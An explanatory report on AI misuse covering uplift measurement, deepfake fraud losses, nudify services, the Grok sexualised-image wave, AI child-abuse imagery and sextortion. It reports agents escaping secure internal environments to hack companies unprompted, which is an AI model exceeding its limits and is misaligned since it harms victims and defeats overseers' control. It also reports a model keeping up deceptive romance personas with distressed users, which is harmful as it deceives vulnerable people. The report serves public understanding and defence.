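# AI misuse: deepfake crime, expert-level help with cyber and biological attacks, and the limits of fully autonomous attacks

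## What do uplift and autonomy mean, and what can each kind of evidence show?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. It includes crime with deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings that AI makes or alters to show a real or invented person doing or saying what they did not. It also includes using AI to break into computers or to pursue biological weapons. The evidence on these kinds of misuse differs greatly. Victims of deepfake fraud can describe what happened and police can trace the bank transfers, while most of what researchers know about AI and biological weapons comes from tests and experiments.

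Misuse differs from an accident in that someone intends the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, and malfunction as a system failing to operate as its developer or user intended. Someone who clones a manager's voice to order a bank transfer is misusing AI, while a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose is malfunctioning, however serious the harm.

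The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing the field has to a common reference. Governments requested it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The second edition, published in February 2026, was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and more than 100 experts contributed. Nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations advised on drafts, as did reviewers from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

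Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of individual harm from deepfakes, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in computer attacks, but left open whether this has made attacks worse overall. They noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. On biology, they reported that several developers had been unable to rule out that their models would help untrained people make a weapon. The developers released these models in 2025 with extra safeguards, meaning measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as refusals, filters and account bans. It was hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds such people back. All this evidence was published before December 2025, which matters most for the finding on autonomous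 attacks.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other resources available to them, such as a search engine. An alarming answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of uplift without that comparison, since the same information may be available in a library.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. The ratio is easy to read and allows comparison between tasks with different scoring, but it doesn't show how well people performed without AI (the baseline).

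Suppose, for example, that 2% of people succeed at a hard task without AI and 4% succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but it has risen by only two percentage points. On an easier task, AI raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, which is a smaller ratio (1.5) but a larger gain (20 points). If 1,000 people tried each task, AI would add 20 successes on the hard one and 200 on the easier one. The 200 would clearly be the bigger problem if both tasks were crimes like fraud, but the 20 might be if the hard task were an attack where one success could kill thousands.

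Published results often give uplift as a ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. On its own, that figure could mean a rise in average score from 2 to 5 out of 100, or from 30 to 76.

The ratio breaks down when nobody succeeds without AI, because dividing by zero makes it infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has enabled someone to do something they couldn't do before. That seems right if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a small study may record no successes even if the true rate is higher. If the rate is 2%, a group of 20 people will have no successes about two times in three, and a single success in the AI group then produces an infinite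 ratio.

The baseline also depends on who the person is. A novice, someone untrained in the field being tested, may lack basic facts, while an expert already knows them and may gain mostly speed. In laboratory work, the novice also lacks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly enables unskilled people to carry out attacks.

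Organisations define "uplift" differently, so two uplift figures may measure different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reserves the term for help to bad actors with harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people involved.

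### Four degrees of AI involvement

Uplift is how much better a person does with AI's help, while autonomy is how much of the work the AI does without the person. Autonomy became a pressing issue with agents, which are AI models that take actions with software tools over many steps instead of only answering questions. Agents are in principle suited to computer intrusions, because an intrusion is a sequence of stages, called the attack chain, that runs from choosing a target to stealing or destroying data.

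In an assisted attack, people carry out the steps and AI supplies advice, text or code. For example, a man who wants to steal a bicycle from his neighbour's locked shed asks a chatbot for advice, then does everything himself.

In a supervised attack, AI carries out most steps while people choose targets and review results. A bicycle thief with a household robot would be supervising it if he picked the shed, let the robot do most of the work, and checked its progress to decide whether it should go on. In an unattended attack, a person launches the system and nobody acts between launch and result, which is what most sources mean by "fully autonomous". This would be the case if the thief told the robot to get him a bicycle, went to bed and found one in the hall in the morning. An attack still counts as unattended if people spent weeks preparing it before the launch.

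Finally, suppose that he is honest and only asks the robot to mend a puncture. There is no pump in the house, so the robot breaks into the neighbour's shed and takes one. The equivalent on a network is an unordered intrusion, in which an AI system breaks into a real computer system that nobody told it to attack. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes real cases in which agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Strictly speaking, an unordered intrusion is an accident, not misuse, but it bears on misuse because it is evidence of what an agent can do when no person is directing its steps.

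*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) defines autonomy differently, using a six-level scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale runs from Level 0, with no tools, to Level 5, at which AI handles every cybersecurity task in all conditions without human intervention. Level 5 requires far more than an unattended attack, which needs to work only once, against one target. Someone who takes autonomy to mean Level 5 could therefore reasonably deny that autonomous attacks exist even after an unattended attack has taken place.

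Autonomy is also distinct from skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy, or how much it acts without the user's involvement, from its capability, or how well it scores on tests. A crude program can attack thousands of badly protected machines unattended, and a very capable model can do more damage when an experienced criminal supervises it than it would alone.

### What each kind of evidence can show

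AI developers regularly publish reports on users they have banned for misuse. These reports are some of the best evidence that real criminals use AI, and of what they use it for, because the developer can read the conversations. They are much weaker evidence of consequences, because the developer often cannot tell whether the attack worked or what the user would have done without the model. The developer also cannot see people who use a competitor's product or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond its developer's control. A rise in the number of bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

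Investigators of a single incident who have access to the victim's machines, the money trail or the AI system's own records can work out who did what, and so which of the four degrees applies. They learn little about how common such cases are. Incident databases don't fully solve this, because they depend on what victims disclose and journalists notice. For the same reason, a lack of reports of a certain kind of attack doesn't establish that no such attack has occurred.

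Capability tests measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, using a set of questions, a hacking competition or a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence). These tests are quick to repeat, which makes them good for tracking progress, but Bengio and colleagues point out that scores can be too high or too low. Scores are too high if the test questions were in the model's training data, or if the test covers isolated skills when a real attack needs all of them in order. They are too low if testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, and outside researchers have sometimes got more out of a model by adding better software around it. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. In biology, testers usually examine one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine a chatbot with a biological design tool,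 an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins.

Claims that a model "beats experts" also depend on how the experts' scores were collected. *Position*, a review of 115 sets of human scores in AI evaluations, concluded that existing methods for collecting such scores are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between models and people.

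Only a trial with people measures uplift directly. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, which should even out differences in talent or motivation, and then compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues propose adding a third condition, in which the AI works alone, to test whether the human contributed anything. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, typically stops once that output appears and rarely includes a comparison group.

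It has become difficult for trials to keep AI away from the comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. Either would tend to make the measured uplift too small. Participants also have to do a harmless substitute, because law and ethics rule out the real task, and it is uncertain how well success at the substitute predicts success at the real task. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials and found methodological problems at every stage.

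Small sample size is perhaps the most serious weakness. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one laboratory trial with eight participants and another with ten, five in each group. If AI raises the true success rate from 40% to 60%, a group of five with AI will still do no better than a group of five without it in about 37% of trials, by chance alone. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a trial of that size is therefore almost no evidence of safety.

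Researchers disagree about what to do about this. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about false alarms. It says that before researchers announce a new effect, the probability of chance alone producing a result at least as extreme should be below 0.5%, rather than the usual 5%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal significance testing for uplift studies and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what participants do. Such a description can explain how a model helps, but a government deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release will probably also want to know how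 much it helps.

Large trials take months, and by the time the results are ready, newer models have come out. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, has warned of a more general version of this problem. Governments need solid evidence to regulate AI well, but the panel said it may arrive too late to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

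Of the sources here, only crime statistics and surveys can indicate how common a harm is. Police figures miss victims who are too embarrassed or afraid to report the crime, and someone defrauded over the phone may never learn whether the voice was cloned. Surveys reach some victims who never went to the police, but they still miss people who do not know that a fake of them exists, and they depend on how well respondents remember events and understand the question. Neither source can easily show that AI caused an increase, because fraud and hacking were common before it.

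### Who has a stake in the result

Much of this evidence comes from companies with something to gain or lose. A developer that reports misuse shows that it monitors its users, and it also advertises how capable its model is. But if it finds dangerous uplift, its own safety policy can require restrictions that cost money and annoy customers. Security vendors sell protection against the attacks they describe. These incentives don't make the reports false, and often nobody else has the data. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every reference that an AI company published or that mostly company-affiliated authors wrote. All four references they cite for the statement that groups linked to nation-states use AI for hacking have one.

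Outsiders can check only some of this evidence. They can rerun a public test on a public model and examine an open-weight model without asking permission, but they cannot read the conversations behind a report on banned accounts or test the stronger models that companies keep for internal use. In biology, developers and governments withhold some results because the details could be dangerous. Secrecy about software flaws is usually temporary. If a company announces that its model has found a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed, outsiders generally have to take its word until the maker releases a fix and the details become public.

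## How do criminals use deepfakes to steal money?

In most deepfake fraud, a criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts, gives a reason for urgency or secrecy, and asks for money. The method is older than AI, but a deepfake makes the impersonation more convincing and sometimes persuades a person who would have doubted an email. How much money criminals steal this way is uncertain.

### What the victim meets

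The simplest scheme is a phone call in a cloned voice. For example, a grandmother hears what sounds like her grandson saying that he has crashed a car and needs money for a lawyer, and she sends it before she has time to think. Criminals also imitate other relatives and close friends. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, victims reported losing over $5 million to these "distress scams" in 2025.

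Criminals who target businesses use deepfakes to imitate an executive's voice or face. They call an employee about a confidential deal and tell them to pay someone quickly and keep it secret. The FBI classifies these cases as business email compromise because the crime usually involves a forged email from the boss. Businesses reported losing over $30 million in 2025 to versions of this crime that involved AI.

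Fake investments account for far more of the reported losses. A victim sees a deepfake video on social media in which a celebrity or chief executive recommends an investment. The advert leads to a chat group of supposed experts and then to a fake trading site, where the victim's balance appears to grow. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear with all of it. Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million that people reported losing to crimes involving AI. That figure covers scams that used AI-written messages as well as those that used deepfakes.

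A romance scam starts with an attractive stranger on a dating app or social media, and AI can now supply the photos, the messages and the voice. Some scammers invent an emergency and ask for money directly, while others spend weeks building trust before they mention an investment. The FBI's figure for losses to romance and confidence scams involving AI is only $19 million, but it probably leaves out the losses of many people who met a scammer on a dating app and then lost their savings on a fake trading site.

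Criminals can also use deepfakes to fool identity checks, and the person whose identity they have stolen may never see the fake. Banks that open accounts online often ask applicants to photograph an identity document and show their face to a camera, and a criminal can use a deepfake to show someone else's face. The FBI describes applicants doing something similar in video job interviews, where their lips don't quite match the voice, or a cough has no matching movement. These applicants usually want access to the employer's computer network, which may be why reported losses from AI-related employment scams were only about $13 million.

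### Two attacks on company payments

The best-known company loss is that of Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam but joined a video call where the finance chief and several colleagues looked and sounded right, though all of them were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totaling about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million according to Fortune (2026), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

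Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had made the fakes in advance from existing video of the staff. The figures on screen mostly gave orders and hardly talked with the employee. If the police are right, the fakes could overcome the employee's doubts about the message without being good enough to hold a conversation, since few junior staff will question a finance chief in front of colleagues.

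In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges in a newer, larger case that remains unproven. They accuse three men of taking about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), police arrested two of them in Spain, in June and August, and the third in Britain in September. Each man faces seven counts, including wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and the United States has requested their extradition. Lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

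*A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes the alleged method, which used two fake voices. A caller who sounds like the managing director tells someone in accounts about a confidential deal and says the firm's solicitors will be in touch. A fake solicitor then calls with the bank details. Heaton, a technology consultant, argues that the second voice was there to stop anyone checking. An employee who is uneasy about the first call gets what looks like independent confirmation, although both calls come from the same criminals.

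Heaton lists the losses of four victims: a British technology company (about $11.5 million), a Florida pet food company ($5.2 million), a Missouri hospital system (nearly $5 million) and a Massachusetts mutual fund company (about $4.6 million). These losses add up to about $26 million, a fifth of the alleged total. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that one suspect boasted of laundering $400 million, but a boast is poor evidence of the real amount. Prosecutors have not named the tools the men allegedly used, so outsiders can't yet judge how sophisticated the fakes were.

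### How much money do people lose?

The best survey of scam victims in the United States is Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026). In January and February 2026, Gallup questioned 5,173 adults from a panel it recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers. Random recruitment matters because people who volunteer for online surveys may differ from the general population. Banks, telecoms companies and technology firms, including JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta, helped pay for the survey.

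About 6% of respondents said they had personally lost money to a scammer in 2025, which implies about 15.1 million victims nationally. To estimate the total loss, Gallup multiplied the share of adults who were victims (5.8%) by the adult population (267 million) and by the average loss ($4,371), and got roughly $68 billion. The average is the least certain part of this estimate because the loss was $500 or less in 56% of the scams, so a few very large losses have a big effect on it. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

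Respondents said that AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of the scams. Applied to 15.1 million victims, this implies about 1.8 million people. The estimate assumes the same share for respondents and other members of their households, because Gallup's 12% covers both while the 15.1 million covers only respondents. The 12% is also based on 472 scams, a group for which Gallup's margin of error is 5.2 percentage points, or about 3.4 points for a share as low as 12%. Sampling error alone could therefore put the number anywhere from about 1.3 million to 2.3 million.

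Gallup relied on respondents to judge whether AI was involved, which adds a source of error that the margin of error doesn't cover. Some may have failed to recognize a cloned voice, and others may have blamed AI for an email that a person wrote. The first mistake is probably more common when the fake is good, so the true share could be well above 12%.

Gallup gives no dollar figure for AI scams, and its sample of about 57 such scams (12% of 472) is too small to produce a reliable one. One extra victim who lost $200,000 would raise the average loss by about $3,500. Attributing 12% of the $68 billion in scam losses to AI scams gives about $8 billion, but this assumes that AI scams cost the same on average as other scams, which nobody has shown. Even a correct figure would include every scam in which AI played some part, and many of those might have succeeded without it.

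The FBI's dollar figures are totals of the losses people report to it. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. AI was involved in 22,364 of those complaints, which accounted for $893 million of the losses. The FBI counts a complaint as involving AI only when the person complaining mentions it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. It had not tracked AI separately before, so the figures can't show a trend. The averages below are the FBI's losses divided by its complaint counts.

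| Type of crime | Losses where AI was mentioned | Share of all losses of that type | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | $19.5 million | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence | $19.0 million | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
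| Employment | $12.6 million | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| All crimes | $893.3 million | 4.3% | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The average loss in complaints that mention AI is almost twice the average for all complaints, mostly because so many of them concern investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI. Within each type of fraud, complaints that mention AI don't consistently have higher losses, and the high average for business email compromise comes from only 135 complaints. The table is therefore weak evidence that AI makes an individual scam more lucrative.

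The New York case suggests that the $30 million figure for business email compromise is much too low. If prosecutors are right, one group stole more than four times that amount over about two years, although some victims were abroad and some thefts happened outside 2025.

Other estimates try to account for unreported crimes. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put US losses to online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion in 2025 and losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion appears to be the FBI's AI figure with a general multiplier applied. Under-reporting is certainly severe, since Gallup found that only 13% of scams reached the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. But a single multiplier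 ignores differences in how often victims report. They reported 20% of losses of $2,000 or more and only 3% of those under $125, and nobody knows whether they report AI scams as often as other scams.

Surveys by security vendors are even weaker evidence. F-Secure, which sells scam protection, estimated that 40 million Americans fell victim to scams in a year, according to TechRadar. Gallup's estimate was 15 million. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a victim, since F-Secure found that only 52% of victims lost money. If that share holds for Americans, about 21 million of them lost money.

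Similar doubts apply to a vendor's September 2026 finding that a quarter of victim firms had lost over $1 million. The percentage covers only victims, and there may be few of them. If 40 of 1,000 surveyed firms had suffered a fraud, a quarter would be ten firms. The person answering may not know the exact loss or whether AI was involved, and firms with a bad experience may be more willing to respond. Such a survey can show that large losses happen, but court records and police investigations are better evidence of them.

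### New fraud or cheaper fraud?

Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia run online fraud on an industrial scale and have strong reasons to automate it. They hold thousands of trafficked people in scam compounds and force them to befriend strangers online and steer those strangers into fake investments. Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated the gangs' software at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes translation tools, reply generators with built-in voice cloning, and a customer database that tracks each victim's progress through the fraud. The database also sets daily contact targets, and the gangs punish workers who miss them.

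Huber stressed that these tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it. One possible reason is that forced labour is so cheap that replacing it saves little. Translation probably matters more, because a worker who speaks one or two languages can now deceive people in many countries. This is a real increase in what workers can do, but nobody has measured it by comparing workers with and without the tools.

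Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much more automated dating-app operation. A Chinese app studio used Anthropic's model Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.4 million messages. Users bought coins in the app to keep talking.

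The studio still needed real people to appear on live video calls and follow users back on social media, so it recruited gig workers and mixed their profiles with the AI ones, at a ratio of about one to three. Claude almost never broke character, even with users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Each conversation looked like ordinary roleplay, with nothing to show that the user was paying under a false impression. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It did not say how much money users lost.

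Long-run figures suggest that AI did not start the growth in fraud. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before generative AI was in wide use, and by between 21% and 33% in each of the three years since. Growth might have slowed further without AI. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies scam compounds, finds that scammers there are rapidly adopting AI tools.

On this evidence, AI mainly makes old kinds of fraud cheaper and extends them to more victims. The fake video meeting comes closest to a new kind. Criminals have long forged emails from the boss, but a cautious employee could once settle any doubts by seeing the boss's face. The fraud at Arup worked because a fake video meeting provided that reassurance.

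### Checks that work without spotting the fake

Some of the best defences against deepfake fraud don't depend on people or software recognising the fake. The most useful is to end the call and ring the person back on a number the company already had on file, because even a perfect imitation of a chief executive does not let a criminal answer the chief executive's phone. The Arup employee eventually checked with head office, and doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss.

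The employee has to start the check, because criminals can arrange a call that seems to confirm the request, as they did with the "solicitor" in the two-voice fraud. Calling a number in the suspicious message or replying through the same account is no safer. Gallup interviewed a woman who agreed to lend $60 to a friend over social media, but a scammer had taken over the friend's account. Another message to that account would have reached the scammer, while a phone call would probably have reached the friend.

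Companies can make the check compulsory, so that a junior employee doesn't have to accuse the boss of being an impostor. Heaton blames the payment process in the New York case for letting a convincing voice authorise a payment. If a second person must confirm any new bank details, a voice alone, real or fake, can't authorise a payment to them. Another woman Gallup interviewed, an accountant, said her workplace has such a rule. One person obtains the payment details and someone else calls to confirm them. She still lost money to a fraudulent advert on social media, when no colleague was checking her payments.

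Families can use the same method by hanging up and calling the relative's usual number, or by agreeing on a code word in advance. It works less well for other schemes. A buyer can't call the celebrity in an advert, so they have to check whether a financial regulator has authorised the firm. In a romance scam, the victim has no earlier, trusted contact with the person. A live video call wouldn't reliably expose the scam either, because the dating-app studio had real people ready to take those calls, and even a flawless deepfake detector would not have flagged them.

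Victims who discover the fraud after paying have a better chance of recovering their money if they act quickly. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop payments in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, PPC Land reports. Cryptocurrency is generally harder to recover than a bank transfer, and it was involved in at least $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. The FBI has also tried warning victims of long-running investment scams before they send more money. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency fraud, 78% of whom had not realised they were being scammed. The bureau estimates that these warnings saved about $226 million.

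## How are deepfakes used for sexual abuse and blackmail?

A sexual deepfake makes a real person appear naked or in a sexual act. People make them to humiliate someone they know, for their own gratification, or to blackmail the person shown. Unlike a deepfake used for fraud, a sexual deepfake can do harm without fooling anyone. A girl is humiliated when her classmates pass round a fake nude of her, even if they all know it is fake.

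### Nudify services

A nudify service is a website or app that turns a photo of a clothed person into one where they appear naked. Forgers could do this before AI, but it took skill and time. Later, AI image models could depict a particular person from as few as 20 photographs, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an online community that trades such images. Twenty photographs are harder to find of a teacher or a neighbour than of a film star, but nudify services need only one. Almost any portrait from the internet will do, and the first few images are free, according to Koever's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). The abuser can therefore be an ex-partner, a colleague or a 13-year-old with a phone.

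The targets are overwhelmingly women. Of 20 popular nudify apps, 19 specialise in undressing women, according to a study cited in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). Web traffic gives only a rough idea of how much these services are used, because some visitors leave without making an image and others make dozens. The leading nudify sites drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, more than six million of them from the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

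In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

That figure includes only eight members, all women, who had manipulated sexual images live on a site at the time, or about one in 35 women members. For another 22 members, the search found pages that link to a nudify tool beside the politician's biography or portrait, which in effect encourages visitors to make the image themselves. Many of the remaining results are search listings whose content may have disappeared or never existed. However, the search could not reach private chats, where an image of a less famous person is more likely to circulate.

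### The Grok images of January 2026

The largest known wave of sexualised deepfakes came from Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, and on 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photos. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that users then flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Grok posted the images publicly, whereas a nudify site gives them to the person who asked. One schoolgirl had uploaded a selfie taken before school, and Grok turned it into a picture of her in a bikini.

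One estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million in 11 days. It estimated that about 23,000 of those 3 million showed children.

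The New York Times estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, published by The Decoder, gives the period as nine days. The Center's estimate of 3 million also includes images of men and children. Newswav reports that the Center's figure for women alone was almost two million, which is closer to the Times estimate.

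Sampling error hardly matters for the estimate of 3 million images, since a sample of 20,000 gives the share to within about 0.7 percentage points. It matters more for the estimate of images of children, which must rest on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Judgement is a larger source of doubt, because someone has to decide whether a picture of a person in a bikini is sexualised and whether the person looks under 18. Neither total measures the number of victims, since one woman may appear in hundreds of images and some users may have altered photos of themselves.

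X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. The Star reported that people who didn't pay could still use it after the first change. The Center's count ends on 8 January, so it can't show whether either measure worked.

Governments reacted quickly. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok (*Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, 2026). The British government also pressed X to comply fully with UK law (Gilmour, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, 2026). In May, EU lawmakers agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes, a decision that *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (Brussels Signal, 2026) links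 to the outrage over Grok.

### AI-made images of child abuse

The longest-running counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. In the first half of 2026, its analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 40% in the title compares six months with twelve, and the monthly average was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

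Those figures cover only still images. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026) found that the number of AI-generated videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Analysts put 65% of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most extreme legal class, compared with 43% of the criminal videos not made with AI.

These are counts of files, and the number of children is unknown. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that the same child may appear repeatedly and that some creators produce large sets showing one child. The totals also depend on where analysts look. More searching could explain part of the rise in images, but it is unlikely to explain the jump in videos from 13 to more than 3,000.

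These images often depict real children. Offenders can alter an ordinary photo of a child or train a model on photos of a survivor's past abuse to generate new material. The Internet Watch Foundation says AI-generated material also increases the risk that viewers will go on to abuse children in person. This is plausible but harder to establish, because people who seek out such images may already be more likely to offend.

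Children report faked images of themselves to Report Remove, a confidential British helpline that the Internet Watch Foundation runs with the counselling service Childline. The charity's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed the imagery was illegal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 ones. The helpline received 1,894 reports of all kinds in 2025, so about one in five involved a suspected fake.

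Helpline figures have the same gaps as police figures, and they can also rise simply because more children learn about the service. A survey of a random sample of schoolchildren would better show how common the abuse is.

### Blackmail

In sexual blackmail, often called sextortion, someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more images. The blackmailer used to need a real picture, and usually got it by posing as a romantic interest and persuading the victim to send one. Deepfakes remove that step, so a boy who has never sent anyone a nude can now receive a fake one of himself, along with a demand for money and a list of his friends. The threat can still work because he can't be sure his friends will believe the picture is fake.

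It is unclear how often this happens. Analysts confirmed that 1,175 of the reports made to Report Remove in 2025 contained child abuse imagery, and more than a third of those involved sextortion, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says that by October 2026 sextortion reports had already passed the 2025 total, and that 95% involved boys. These figures include sextortion with both real and fake pictures.

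The 95% is weak evidence that real pictures may still be more common than fakes in blackmail. Nudify services mostly specialise in women, and nearly all the AI-generated abuse images that analysts find show girls. If most blackmailers relied on the same tools, more of their victims might be girls. But blackmailers may prefer boys for other reasons and may use other software. Police records would help only if officers noted whether each image was fake.

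### Harm when nobody asks for money

Much of this abuse has no financial motive. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU ban, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* that nudification apps serve to humiliate, degrade and objectify people. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the children's charity that runs the Childline counselling service, says that children who call about fake images are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn". Counsellors' accounts show what kind of harm occurs, but not how common or lasting it is.

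Women in public life can also face this abuse as part of the job. Shultz and colleagues found that it affects all the major political groups and that more visible politicians are more likely to face it. They call it a systemic threat to women in European politics. Their audit measures exposure to the abuse, but doesn't test whether it drives women out of politics or keeps them from standing for office.

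A sexual deepfake can harm its victim even if nobody believes it is real, so telling viewers that it is fake does little to help. On 2 December 2026, the EU began requiring labels on AI-generated content that had been exempt during a transition period. The same day, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that transparency was "not nearly enough" for sexual deepfakes.

### Removing the images

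Lawmakers have tried to get images taken down and to ban the tools that make them. The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain has also adopted a 48-hour rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

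A deadline helps a victim who would otherwise wait weeks for a reply. But the victim has to find the image first, and anyone can copy it in the meantime. At the pace the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have produced more than half a million sexualised images in 48 hours. Large platforms have staff to handle requests, but Shultz and colleagues find that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore.

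Search listings can remain even after a website is taken down. For 26 members of the European Parliament, the same audit found listings for websites that were already offline, in some cases because authorities had seized them. Someone who searched for the politician's name could still see that such a page had existed. The audit recommends that search engines automatically drop every result from a seized site.

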